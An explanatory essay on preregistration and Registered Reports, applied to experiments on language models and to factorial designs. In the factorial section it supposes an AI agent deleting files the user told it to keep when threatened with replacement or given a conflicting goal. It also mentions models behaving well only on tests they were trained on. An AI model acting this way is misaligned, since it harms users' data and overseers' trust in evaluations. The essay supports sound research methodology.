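A preregistration is a study plan that a researcher writes before the data can influence it. It states the hypotheses, the variables and how the researcher will measure them, the procedure, the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the statistical test. The researcher posts it before collecting data, on an independent site that dates it and prevents later edits. Psychologists mostly use the Open Science Framework, which the nonprofit Center for Open Science runs. The plan can stay private until the researcher publishes the study.

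In 1966, the psychologist David Bakan suggested a minimal version of preregistration, a central registry where researchers would record, before collecting data, whether they would count differences in both directions or only in the predicted one. In Yang and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, that choice alone determines whether the popularity result is significant.

### How readers use the record

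A reader compares the published paper with the plan. If the paper reports the registered test, the data cannot have influenced the choice of test, so the chance of a false positive stays at the stated 5%. An analysis missing from the plan is exploratory. It may still be worth reporting, but forking paths make its p-value unreliable. If the paper leaves out a registered analysis, the reader should ask why.

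Researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan, such as a failed statistical assumption or a reviewer's suggestion. Readers need to know what changed and whether it affected the results. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) quotes a good example, in which researchers had excluded eight participants under a registered rule and four more who had clearly ignored the instructions. They explained which exclusions were in the plan and reported that including the other four changed none of the results.

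A vague plan gives little protection. A plan worded only as "We will exclude inattentive participants" leaves the researcher free to define inattention after seeing which definition produces a significant result. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, quotes a standard from Wicherts and colleagues, under which an ideal preregistration describes every step, allows only one interpretation of each, and rules out any additional steps.

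Early plans often fell far short of this. Claesen and colleagues collected 38 plans for studies in articles that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, but could not use 11 of them. In four cases they could not tell which document was the final plan or could not find it where the article said it was. The other seven lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis.

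### Publication bias and Registered Reports

Medicine adopted registration first. According to Maziarz, clinical trial registries date from the 1960s, when they were meant to help doctors recruit patients. They later became a way to find trials with unpublished results. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by 2005 leading medical journals required registration. At first the registry did not collect the main outcome or the analysis, so it could expose unpublished trials but did little to prevent p-hacking.

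Kaplan and Irvin compared large trials from before and after 2000, when registration became mandatory. The tested treatment showed a benefit in 17 of the 30 earlier trials and 2 of the 25 later ones. This is consistent with registration making it harder to hide disappointing results, but the trials may also have changed in other ways.

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers to submit, and journals to accept, significant results more often than nonsignificant ones. It can mislead readers even if every study follows its plan. Suppose 100 laboratories each register and run one test of an effect that does not exist. About five will get a significant result. If only those five publish, readers will see five preregistered studies that all report an effect. They could find the other 95 plans in a registry, but not the results unless the laboratories had posted them.

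In a Registered Report, researchers submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan to a journal before they collect the data, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then collect the data and add the results and discussion. According to TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines*, reviewers then check that the hypotheses have not changed, the researchers followed the registered procedure and any added analyses are sound. In the example above, all 100 laboratories would publish, so readers would see the five false positives next to 95 null results.

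*Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces the format to the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, where Martin Johnson introduced an early version in the mid-1970s. The psychology and neuroscience journal *Cortex* launched the modern version in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025). The main drawback is that researchers often wait months for approval before they can collect data. After approval, they can make only minor changes, with the editor's permission.

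### Effects on published results

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 standard psychology articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

A figure of 96% is hard to explain without biased reporting, because studies with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would support only 80% of their hypotheses even if every one were true. But the gap between the two formats may also reflect which effects researchers study in each. They may choose a Registered Report when they already doubt an effect, for example to retest a disputed finding, and this would lower the success rate even if the format did nothing to prevent p-hacking. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias a plausible but unproven factor.

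Registered Reports seem to be at least as good as standard papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable standard papers on 19 criteria. The Registered Reports scored much higher on rigor and about the same on novelty and creativity.

Registered Reports combine preregistration with early review and guaranteed publication, so their results cannot show the effect of preregistration alone. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) therefore excludes them. It matches each of 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with an unregistered study from the same year that cited many of the same sources.

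| Measure | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size (as a correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| P-values with an error that changed the conclusion | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

Only the differences in power analyses and sample size were statistically significant. The result in the first row does not establish that preregistration fails to prevent p-hacking. With 68% as the baseline, the 99% confidence interval allows for a rate of positive results from about 55% to 79% in preregistered studies, so preregistration could have lowered the rate by ten points.

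The researchers also counted results differently in the two groups. In preregistered studies they counted the results that matched a registered hypothesis, but in the others they counted almost everything in the results section, including minor results that nobody had much reason to p-hack. This probably helps explain why the rate for unregistered studies was so far below the 96% that Scheel and colleagues found, and it could hide a real difference between the groups.

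The larger samples do not prove that preregistration improves research either. Researchers who preregister may be more careful to begin with, as van den Akker and colleagues acknowledge.

Other comparisons also found fewer positive results in preregistered studies. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64% of preregistered studies and 79% of others, with median correlations of 0.16 and 0.36. Toth and colleagues found positive results in 48% of preregistered studies and 66% of others. But both preregistered samples included some Registered Reports. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research linking brain measures to psychological traits, reports at least one significant result in 81% of preregistered studies and 97% of others. However, only 26 of its 515 studies were preregistered. The evidence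 that Registered Reports reduce bias is therefore stronger than the evidence for ordinary preregistration.

### Plans that researchers did not follow

Ordinary preregistration might have little effect partly because researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen and colleagues compared the 27 usable plans in their sample with the published studies. Two studies (7%) followed the plan completely, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 had at least one undisclosed deviation. (Maziarz mistakenly cites the 7% as the share that deviated.) Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion criteria (12 studies).

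Many of these changes may have been harmless. Some researchers told Claesen and colleagues that removing duplicate IP addresses was too routine to mention. Claesen and colleagues did not judge how much each deviation mattered, and their small sample came from 2015 to 2017, when preregistration was new to psychology. But later checks in other fields also found undisclosed deviations. Heirene and colleagues found them in 65% of 20 gambling studies, and *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* reports that only 28% of the papers it checked had no deviations or disclosed them all. Leaving out whole hypotheses is more serious, and Maziarz cites research showing that about half of preregistered psychology studies left out at least one.

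Disclosing a deviation can be simple. Van den Akker and colleagues preregistered their own comparison, then realized that counting predictions of no effect would make it unfair. They left those predictions out, explained why, and reported the result both without them (p = 0.96) and with them (p = 0.98).

A prominent paper that seemed to show the benefits of preregistration misreported what it had preregistered. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues, including the executive director of the Center for Open Science, reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 86% of attempts to replicate 16 newly discovered effects had succeeded. They credited practices such as preregistration and large samples. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer pointed out that the project originally set out to study whether effects shrink as scientists investigate them. The analyses of replicability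 were not preregistered, although Protzko and colleagues said they were.

The journal retracted the paper on September 24, 2024. The retraction notice, quoted in Market Designer (2024), also says that the researchers chose outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024), who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, describes finding only a handful of the preregistrations that supposedly existed for the pilot studies.

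The retraction shows that this paper is not good evidence that preregistration works, but it does not show that preregistration fails. Critics could check the paper's claim of preregistration against the project's public records, but the paper had already passed peer review with that claim in it.

### Objections and replies

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In *Is preregistration worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the theory and the statistical model. For example, a theory might hold that social pressure increases sycophancy without specifying the kind of pressure. A registered prediction about appeals to popularity would then be little more than a guess. If it failed, the theory's supporters could say that another kind of pressure would have worked. Szollosi and colleagues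 also see little reason to expect preregistration to help researchers develop better theories. In *Arrested Theory Development* (2021), Szollosi and Donkin blame psychology's failed replications on theories that can be adjusted to fit almost any result.

A reply from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet accepts that testing a weak theory openly does not make it stronger, and that strong theories may need preregistration less because they leave less room for HARKing. But even a fairly precise theory rarely determines which participants to exclude or when to stop collecting data, and preregistration can settle those choices. A conference talk, *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (SIPS, 2025), adds that few people have the time and skill to judge whether a theory is strong; a dated prediction is easier for them to check.

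Others argue that the order of prediction and data is irrelevant, because how well data support a hypothesis depends only on the relationship between the two. Rubin and Donkin argue that an exploratory test can sometimes be more compelling than a confirmatory one. Rubin (2025) adds that neither statisticians nor philosophers of science have agreed on a formal definition of the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory tests.

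Defenders answer that the testing procedure matters as well as the data. Error Statistics' *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) defends preregistration on logical as well as social grounds. The best-known logical argument draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severity, which holds that a result supports a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. By this standard, the best result from 20 independent tests is weak evidence, much weaker than a single registered test with the same p-value, because at least one of the 20 would probably be significant even if none of the effects existed.

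Preregistration helps readers check whether they have seen every test a researcher ran, which they usually cannot tell otherwise. The critics are right that the date itself does not matter, since readers could correct for all 20 tests if the researcher reported them, whenever the hypotheses were written. Rubin objects that preregistration cannot help readers check this if researchers may deviate from it. His objection holds for undisclosed deviations, but when a researcher reports the registered result next to the revised one, readers still have the result of the original test.

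Maziarz argues that even perfect preregistration would not solve the replication crisis, because researchers can do the equivalent of p-hacking before they register. Journals reward novel results, and many results depend on small design choices, so experienced researchers can register the design most likely to give them a publishable result. For example, they could enroll only the patients most likely to benefit from a drug, or compare it with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that mimics the drug's side effects. The literature would then be full of contradictory results even if every team followed its plan exactly.

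Maziarz accepts that preregistration makes individual results more credible. If researchers choose a design from experience and then test it once on new data, the chance of a false positive is still 5%. But they may have selected a real effect that depends on the design, just as repeated revision can select one wording of a prompt. A detailed record helps later researchers spot that dependence. Registered Reports also weaken the incentive to seek surprising results, which no longer improve the chance of publication, and they let reviewers object to a poorly chosen placebo before the trial starts. But neither preregistration nor a Registered Report shows whether an effect would survive a different design. To find out, researchers have to vary the design or the analysis, and Maziarz suggests analyzing the data in many defensible ways.

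### What each protection depends on

Preregistration can guarantee that the results did not shape the hypothesis or the test only if researchers register the study before the data exist. If the data already exist, readers have to trust that the researchers had not looked at them, unless an archive controls access and can confirm this. Even with new data, the guarantee covers only the results of the registered study, since earlier pilot results may have shaped the whole plan.

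Outside review is needed to correct a flawed design before data collection and to commit a journal to publishing null results. It is also the most reliable way to make researchers follow their plans or explain why they didn't. Ordinary preregistration doesn't include outside review. For example, nobody reviewed the plans when *Psychological Science* awarded its early badges.

Without new data or a journal's help, researchers can label exploratory analyses, report every measure and explain deviations from their plans. These disclosures let readers judge how much freedom the researchers had, but do not limit that freedom. They also depend on the researchers' honesty unless someone compares the paper with the record, as Bak-Coleman and Devezer did.

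## Whether preregistration works for experiments on language models

Psychologists who preregister an experiment usually cannot know its results, because the participants have not yet taken part. But a researcher studying a released language model can run the whole experiment privately, look at the results, register the experiment and then run it again to collect the official data. The registration will still predate the official data, and readers cannot see the private run.

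Suppose a researcher tries fifteen wordings of an appeal to popularity on the same 200 questions at temperature 0. None has a real effect on questions of this kind, but one produces a significant result by chance. If the researcher registers that wording and reruns it on the same 200 questions, the result will almost certainly be significant again, because greedy decoding gives nearly the same answers each time. With 200 new questions, the chance of a significant result in the predicted direction is 2.5%.

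### The one-dollar experiment

In *Large language models as simulated economic agents* (2023), Horton, Filippas and Manning raised an early objection to preregistering experiments on language models. Vaccaro quotes their argument that preregistration works when experiments are expensive, but has no obvious benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment".

Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because registration can limit researchers as cost once did. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of published studies, are a precedent. Reanalyzing published studies costs almost nothing, and a researcher can decide which ones to include after seeing their results. Registries for these reviews, such as PROSPERO, now have wide support for this reason.

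The reply is right about the danger but overstates how much preregistration helps. Preregistration restricts only what a researcher does after registering, so trying fifteen wordings beforehand is as easy as it was without it. The restriction is useful if the registered run could still turn out differently from the pilot.

### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro's registration template has fields for the details that a general psychology form would leave out. The last column of the table gives invented entries for an experiment like the one by Yang and colleagues.

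| Field | What the researcher records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact snapshot, API version and access dates; for open weights, the file's hash and any quantization | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, Anthropic's API, one stated week |
| Prompts | Every system message, user message and example, word for word | 200 questions and the exact pressure sentence |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p, top-k, seeds, and limits on tokens, time and retries | Temperature 1, up to 2,000 tokens, one retry after a server error |
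| Refusals and unusable replies | Whether to exclude them, retry them, fill them in or count them separately | Refusals form their own category |
| Judge | Snapshot, prompt, and what to do if judges disagree or refuse | Two judges; a person settles disagreements |
| Confirmatory analysis | Main outcome, statistical test and decision rule | Difference in adoption rates, paired by question |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and models the researcher tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | Fifteen wordings on two models; kept the strongest |
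| Robustness checks | Every other prompt, model and setting, with a promise to report them all | Four more wordings |
| Staged decisions | Rules for changing the design after a first stage | Harder questions if accuracy is above 90% |
| Sharing | Where the outputs and code will go, and a statement that data collection has not begun | A public archive |

Staged decisions let researchers adjust a study without choosing the adjustment after seeing its effect. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%. The researcher must register this rule before the pilot data arrive.

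The pilot history is the only field that deals directly with unrecorded queries. A reader who learns from it that the researcher tried fifteen wordings on the same questions can demand stronger evidence, such as a p-value below 0.05/15, or about 0.003.

One objection is that researchers can lie about their pilots. Vaccaro accepts this but argues that a registration creates a record that makes lying riskier, especially if researchers also share their raw outputs. This argument works well for lies about what happened after registration, such as quietly dropping a model, but less well for lies about the pilot, because the pilot's outputs are not part of the registered study. If a researcher tried fifteen wordings and reported two, the record would not show the other thirteen. Honest researchers may also lose count, which they can prevent by logging every call from the first day of the project.

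Another objection is that any single registered specification is arbitrary. Vaccaro agrees that one specification cannot show that a result is general, and notes that researchers can register a set of specifications with a rule for combining the results. Readers can still tell which test was confirmatory even if only one specification is registered.

Vaccaro also considers the worry that registration would discourage unexpected discoveries. The template lets researchers explore freely if they label the results as exploratory. They can then register a second study to test what they found. This works well with language models, since a follow-up may take a day instead of a year.

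### Testing the next model to come out

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, proposes a way to stop researchers from knowing the result in advance. Researchers first develop the experiment on current models, trying as many versions as they like. They then register the full procedure and which future models are eligible, and run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model to come out. They cannot query that model before registering, so no pilot can reveal its outputs.

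The plan has to describe eligible models exactly enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. Otherwise a researcher could reject an inconvenient model as unsuitable and wait for another. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting thresholds, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan should also say what happens if a company launches a new family, or if the model gives too many unusable answers. In their own registration, they would discard a model if more than half of its outputs were invalid.

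Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks in which the true effect was zero. In each, a hypothetical researcher uses a language model to label data and wants a particular result. In the first task, the researcher wants to show that AI wrote many of the peer reviews at a scientific conference. The 100 reviews date from 2020, before the public had access to capable language models, so the true figure is presumably zero. They counted a false effect if a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written.

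In the second task, the researcher wants to show that a diet program works. The model receives a list of what a person ate on two consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories. There was no program between the two days, and the second day was lower in calories for 49 of the 100 people. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. They randomized which day came first in the prompt so that a model favoring one position would not create an effect.

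Thomas and colleagues ran both tasks with 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations nudged the model toward the desired answer, for example by describing the diet program as promising. Others changed the temperature or put ten items into one prompt. Whenever a configuration produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released. On the peer reviews, 17 of 23 false effects disappeared (73.9%, 95% confidence interval 53.5–87.5%). On the diets, 32 of 44 disappeared (72.7%, 95% confidence interval 58.2–83.7%).

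Fourteen of the 20 models were already available when the researchers registered this study on March 25, 2026, so most of these comparisons are retrospective. The first eligible model released after that date was Grok 4.20, on March 31. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on GPT-5.4, the model released just before registration, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20. The registration had not listed GPT-5.4 among the pilot models. Five configurations had produced a false effect on GPT-5.3, which was released two days before GPT-5.4, and none of them produced one on Grok 4.20.

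The protocol also worked when the imaginary researcher was more strategic. If the researcher registered the configuration with the strongest false effect, or the one that had worked most often so far, it still failed on the next model at least 60% of the time. When only one company's models were eligible, it failed at least 50% of the time, but some of those comparisons involved very few cases.

A researcher who registered on a random day between August 7, 2025 and May 27, 2026 would have waited a median of only 10.3 days, and a mean of 14.5, for the next eligible model to come out.

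Waiting for a new model without preregistering would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration produced a false effect under at least one configuration, so a researcher free to try different configurations could still have found one.

### Whether the protection comes from the new model

Most false effects disappeared on the next model, but many might also have disappeared in new data from the same model. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, if a model's answers to the 100 diet questions were fair coin flips, its score would miss the 53% threshold about 69% of the time, close to the 72.7% of cases in which the next model missed it. A lucky result would therefore disappear about as often in any independent repetition.

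The full set of results supports this reading. Across all models and configurations with valid outputs, 140 of 184 diet scores (76%) missed the threshold. A configuration that had worked on one model was therefore barely more likely than any other to work on the next (27% compared with 24%).

Most of the false effects in the diet task were also small. Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose a threshold below the usual significance cutoff to detect small shifts. According to them, a score needs to reach 59% to be significant at the 5% level with 100 pairs, and only two of the 44 did. An ordinary significance test would therefore have rejected nearly all of these effects without a new model.

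The registered test is too small to settle the matter. Six of its seven cases came from the diet task, and five of those six disappeared. Six independent coin-flip scores would include at least five misses about 40% of the time. The six cases were also not independent, because they used only two prompts, each with three sampling settings.

Coin flips are only a rough comparison, since every model judged the same 100 pairs. A model that misjudges a pair once may well do so again, so a false effect could survive a rerun on the same pairs. Two configurations give a hint of how often this happens, because each was effectively a rerun of the other. They used the same prompt at temperature 0 and differed only in top-p, which should make no difference under greedy decoding. Twelve of their scores reached the threshold. Four of those 12 fell below it in the rerun on the same model, and seven did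 when the same configuration was run on the next model. Testing on a new model may therefore add some protection against false effects, but 12 overlapping cases are too few to be sure.

The peer reviews provide clearer evidence that a new model can help. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged ten reviews at a time, it labeled 11–13 of the 100 human reviews as AI-written under each of the three sampling settings. An error that consistent would recur in a rerun and probably also appear with new reviews. The next model to give valid outputs in each configuration labeled none of the 100 as AI-written. Testing another model can therefore remove a false effect specific to one model, which more data from the same model cannot do.

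Some quirks, however, are common to several models. The basic prompt with ten reviews at a time produced a false effect on four of the five models released from Claude Opus 4.5 through Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across the review task, 26% of false effects recurred on the next model, although only 12% of all valid scores were false effects. A researcher who tests many models before registering may find a configuration that exploits a weakness most of them have, and the next model may have it too.

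A better test would compare the next model with the original model on new reviews or new diets. Thomas and colleagues made a similar comparison only for real effects, resampling the diet data so that the second day was truly lower in 55–95% of pairs. The next model detected the effect about as often as the original model did on another resample. Switching models therefore does not seem to make real effects in the data harder to find, but nobody has measured how many false effects new data alone would remove.

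### Claims about one named model

In both tasks, the language model is an instrument for measuring something else. A real effect of a diet program should appear no matter which competent model reads the food diaries. In a behavioral experiment, the model is the subject, so a different result on the next model may mean only that the two models differ. The protocol therefore cannot confirm or refute a claim about one named model.

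Even when a claim is about language models in general, the first eligible model is only one model, and its developer may have trained it to avoid the behavior being studied. A researcher can register several later models and commit to reporting the results for all of them, as Thomas and colleagues did for five follow-up models.

The protocol also assumes that the researcher has no early access. A company can query its own model for months before release, and may let outside testers do so too. Both have to register before they first have access.

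For a claim about a named model that is already available, the researcher needs new test material instead. In the sycophancy example, that means questions the researcher has never run on that model. A claim about appeals to popularity in general would also require new wordings. Ideally, a colleague would write this material and release it only after the researcher had registered the analysis.

New data help only if they include a fresh sample of the part of the experiment that could have produced the result by chance. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) studies how the open-weight model Gemma 4 12B explains a whistleblower's motives. In the scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing for treatments that never happened. The model rates statements that attribute motives to the doctor, such as wanting to harm others or wanting to do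 the right thing. Wu and Shi compared these ratings with an estimate of each motive from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt.

They developed the method in a pilot, registered it, and ran it again with 200 new simulated respondents per condition. For each respondent, the model answered as a person from a short description with an age, a gender and student status. In every cell, the results were within 0.02 of the pilot's, on a scale where 1 is the distance between texts that state a motive and texts that state its opposite.

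The replication is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two runs had almost everything in common. They used the same model, scenario and survey questions, and the same 70 everyday events that Wu and Shi had written to calibrate the measurements. The simulated respondents differed, but their descriptions barely affected the ratings. The second run shows that the result did not depend on which respondents the researchers drew, but it could not test whether the result depends on the scenario. The pilot had also made the second run's outcome almost certain.

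### How researchers kept to their plans

Wu and Shi reported their unsuccessful predictions. Their first registration, which covered only malice, predicted that the internal measurement would be higher than the model's rating, as if the final answer suppressed it. It also predicted that this gap would be larger in the finished model than in the version without instruction training. The first prediction failed. The second test was uninformative because the version without instruction training gave nearly the same ratings to texts that stated a malicious motive and texts that did not.

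They also listed several departures from that plan. For example, they changed how they calibrated the scale and, after a first analysis, adopted a new way of calculating uncertainty. Then they registered a second study of four motives, with competing predictions for each and a rule for deciding between them. In the two conditions the rule covered, the model's ratings of duty exceeded the internal measurement by 0.49 and 0.61. For self-interest and malice, the ratings and the internal measurement did not differ significantly.

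The paper follows the registered rule here, but the rule is weak because it counted a confidence interval that included zero as support for "no difference". Even a very imprecise measurement would pass that test. For self-interest in one condition, the interval ran from −0.21 to 0.13, which is consistent with some suppression. A better rule would have specified in advance how small a difference had to be to count as none.

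*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports four registered studies of harnesses. A harness is everything around a model that can affect its score, including prompts, token limits, retry rules and the code that reads the answers. The project began when an automatic search for a better harness reported a gain that held up on a second set of questions. An audit then found that the software had been sending the model the correct answers as part of the conversation. The second set of questions had not revealed the error because it was run with the same software.

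Xu and Chen then introduced six known faults, one at a time, and checked whether replication would reproduce the resulting distortion. It clearly did in nine of 20 cases, although the design largely guaranteed this in seven of those nine. Preregistration has the same weakness, because researchers who follow the plan exactly will repeat any bug in the registered code. They also need to check the pipeline directly, for example by comparing the number of tokens sent with the number in the intended prompt. That check detected the leaked answers and flagged none of the pipelines without faults.

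Xu and Chen report all 65 primary results of their first two studies, including the inconclusive ones. Their plans still changed in places. For the fourth study, they added a hypothesis after seeing pilot data, although the pilot's rules forbade this. They made the change before registering the study and disclosed it in the registration.

The fourth study tested whether an automatic prompt search produces prompts that do worse on questions with the rarer answer when 80% of its practice questions have the same answer. The results suggested that it does in all four combinations of model and task. In a fact-checking task, for instance, Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 74.9% of the questions with the rarer answer when using prompts from a balanced search, but 57.6% when using prompts from an 80:20 search.

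However, the researchers did not follow their plan to compute a hash of every request and store the list before the main data collection began. Instead, they saved the hashes as they sent the requests. They mentioned this in an addendum but did not call it a deviation. After the results were in, they had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, review the analysis. Codex pointed out that under the plan's own rules this was a deviation, and that any deviation made all of the study's results purely descriptive.

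Xu and Chen accepted this and removed the confirmatory label from all 12 claims, five of which had met their registered criteria. None of the 8,426 numbers in the analysis changed. The plan therefore worked as a check on the researchers, unlike the many plans in psychology that researchers departed from without saying so. But the penalty was disproportionate. The missing list made it harder to prove that nobody had altered the requests, but it gave the researchers no opportunity to choose a favorable analysis. A plan can avoid this problem by stating which deviations would affect which claims, and by removing confirmatory status only for deviations that could have changed the result.

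### Embargoes, hashes and public prompts

Public registration has a disadvantage in experiments on language models, because models may later train on the registered prompts. Lin warns that a model may then solve a reasoning test by recalling a published example. In a safety experiment, training on the prompts could make a model behave well on the test but not elsewhere. Lin advises researchers not to use well-known test questions word for word, and to compare results across differently worded versions. A large gap between versions suggests that the model is recalling the familiar one.

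The risk that a model has seen the registered prompts depends on when they are published. Publishing them after an experiment cannot change the weights of the snapshot already tested. Publishing them beforehand is riskier if the model can search the web, since it could find the registration during the test. If a registration under the next-model protocol appears ten days before the first eligible model is released, that model has probably finished most of its training. Follow-up models a year later may well have trained on the registration.

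Xu and Chen registered their fourth study with the Open Science Framework under an embargo that would have kept the plan private until July 2027. They ended the embargo early, when they released the paper. The registry independently recorded the registration date even while the plan was private.

Private registration lets a researcher register many studies and mention only the one that succeeds. Thomas and colleagues point out that the Open Science Framework makes registrations public when the embargo ends, and that the registry AsPredicted flags near-duplicates. An embargo with a fixed end date is therefore safer than a registration that can stay private forever, but only if someone looks for the other registrations.

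A researcher can also publish only a hash of the plan and release the plan itself later. A matching hash shows that the plan has not changed, but not when it was written, unless someone independent recorded the hash at the time. The first three harness studies have this weakness. Xu and Chen published the plans and their hashes, but the dates are recorded only in their own private files, so readers can check that the hashes match but have to trust that the plans came before the data. Posting each hash on a public registry the day it was computed would have solved this. If the hidden text is short enough to guess, anyone could test guesses against the hash, so the researcher should add a long random string to the text before computing it.

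Withholding prompts after the study is harder to justify, because readers need them to judge what the experiment tested. Vaccaro and Lin both ask researchers to share exact prompts and raw outputs. Xu and Chen released their plans and summary results but withheld the raw logs and nearly all the benchmark questions. One of their sources, the prediction market Manifold, had let them use its questions on the condition that they not redistribute them. Withholding the material protects the questions but prevents outsiders from rescoring the answers.

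For most behavioral experiments, a reasonable compromise is to register the full prompts under an embargo, publish them once data collection ends, and keep a separate set of similar questions private for testing later models. If the prompts are dangerous, such as requests for help with weapons, the researcher can give the full set to a trusted reviewer and publish a hash of it.

### Early adoption

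Some researchers have begun to register such studies. Xu and Chen list nine others from 2026 that fixed their designs in advance or used related safeguards. One is Gringras's factorial study of safety benchmarks, whose deviations come up later. There is no standard form for registration. Xu and Chen did not use Vaccaro's template, Wu and Shi used AsPredicted, and Thomas and colleagues adapted that site's short form for experiments with language models. Lin's longer template for psychological tests of models also covers how to adapt questions written for people and how to compare a model's scores with people's scores.

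Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to ask authors whether they registered their study and, if not, why not. Reviewers would also ask how many configurations the authors tried. Funding agencies could make registration a condition of grants, as some already do for clinical trials. Thomas and colleagues also suggest that venues encourage registration for the next model.

Neither paper makes separate recommendations for AI developers or for the organizations that test models before release. These groups run experiments that can influence whether a company releases a model, and they often cannot publish their prompts. They could still register a plan under embargo before testing begins and let an outside reviewer compare the plan with the final report.

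## How factorial designs measure interactions

Preregistration protects the tests in a researcher's plan, but testing one condition cannot show what happens in combinations the plan leaves out. Suppose a researcher wants to know when an AI agent takes a harmful action, such as deleting files the user told it to keep, and suspects two causes. One is pressure, a message that the agent will be replaced if the task fails. The other is a conflicting goal, an instruction that the harmful action would help carry out.

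Each cause is a factor, something the experimenter varies, and has two levels, absent and present. A one-factor-at-a-time design changes only one factor from a fixed baseline. Here it needs three cells, or combinations of levels: neither factor, pressure alone and the goal alone. A 2×2 factorial design adds the cell with both. The table gives hypothetical rates of harmful action.

| | No conflicting goal | Conflicting goal | Effect of the goal |
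|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 2% | 5% | +3 points |
| Pressure | 4% | 60% | +56 points |
| Effect of pressure | +2 points | +55 points | |

With only the first three cells, the researcher would add the two separate effects to the baseline and predict 2 + 2 + 3 = 7% for the combination. The actual rate is 60%. The interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect changes with the level of the other:

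interaction = 60 − 4 − 5 + 2 = 53 points

Pressure adds 2 points without the goal and 55 with it, a difference of 53. The goal adds 3 points without pressure and 56 with it, also a difference of 53.

Factorial designs come from agricultural research. In 1926 Sir John Russell, director of the Rothamsted research station in England, advised farmers that an experiment should address only one question at a time. His statistician, Fisher, disagreed. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926), he wrote of nature that "if we ask her a single question, she will often refuse to answer" until the experimenter brings in another topic. *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (Speed, 1990) reports that Fisher could not yet point to any experiment successfully run on his principles, but that researchers in many countries were using them within a decade.

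### Main effects and effects from the baseline

A main effect is the effect of a factor averaged over the levels of the other factors. The main effect of pressure is (2 + 55)/2 = 28.5 points, and that of the goal is (3 + 56)/2 = 29.5 points. Pressure adds 2 points in one setting and 55 in the other, so with an interaction this large the researcher should report its effect in each setting separately.

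When factors do not interact, averaging over the other factors makes a factorial design more efficient than changing one factor at a time. With two factors and 300 outputs, the one-factor-at-a-time design has three cells of 100 and measures each effect by comparing 100 outputs with 100. The 2×2 design has four cells of 75 and uses every output to estimate both main effects, so each comparison is between 150 outputs and 150. The one-factor-at-a-time design would need 450 outputs to match that precision. With five factors and equal cells, it would need three times as many outputs as the factorial design.

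*Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) illustrates main effects and interactions with a trial on peas. The total yields from six plots per treatment were 317.3 pounds with no fertilizer, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen therefore added 47.8 pounds without potash and 19.6 with it, and the average of the two, 33.7, is its main effect. Yates points out that an experimenter who tested nitrogen only on ground treated with potash would have judged its effect trivial.

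Some papers measure interactions against effects from the baseline instead of main effects. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested five OpenAI models on 164 programming problems. They varied the output format (free, JSON or XML), the persona (none, a developer or a senior developer) and the urgency of the request (none, moderate or extreme), which gives 27 cells. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt and 79.3% when only the JSON requirement was added, so the effect of JSON from the baseline was a gain of 5.5 points. But its main effect, averaged over all the personas and levels of urgency, was a drop in accuracy from 78.1% to 75.4%.

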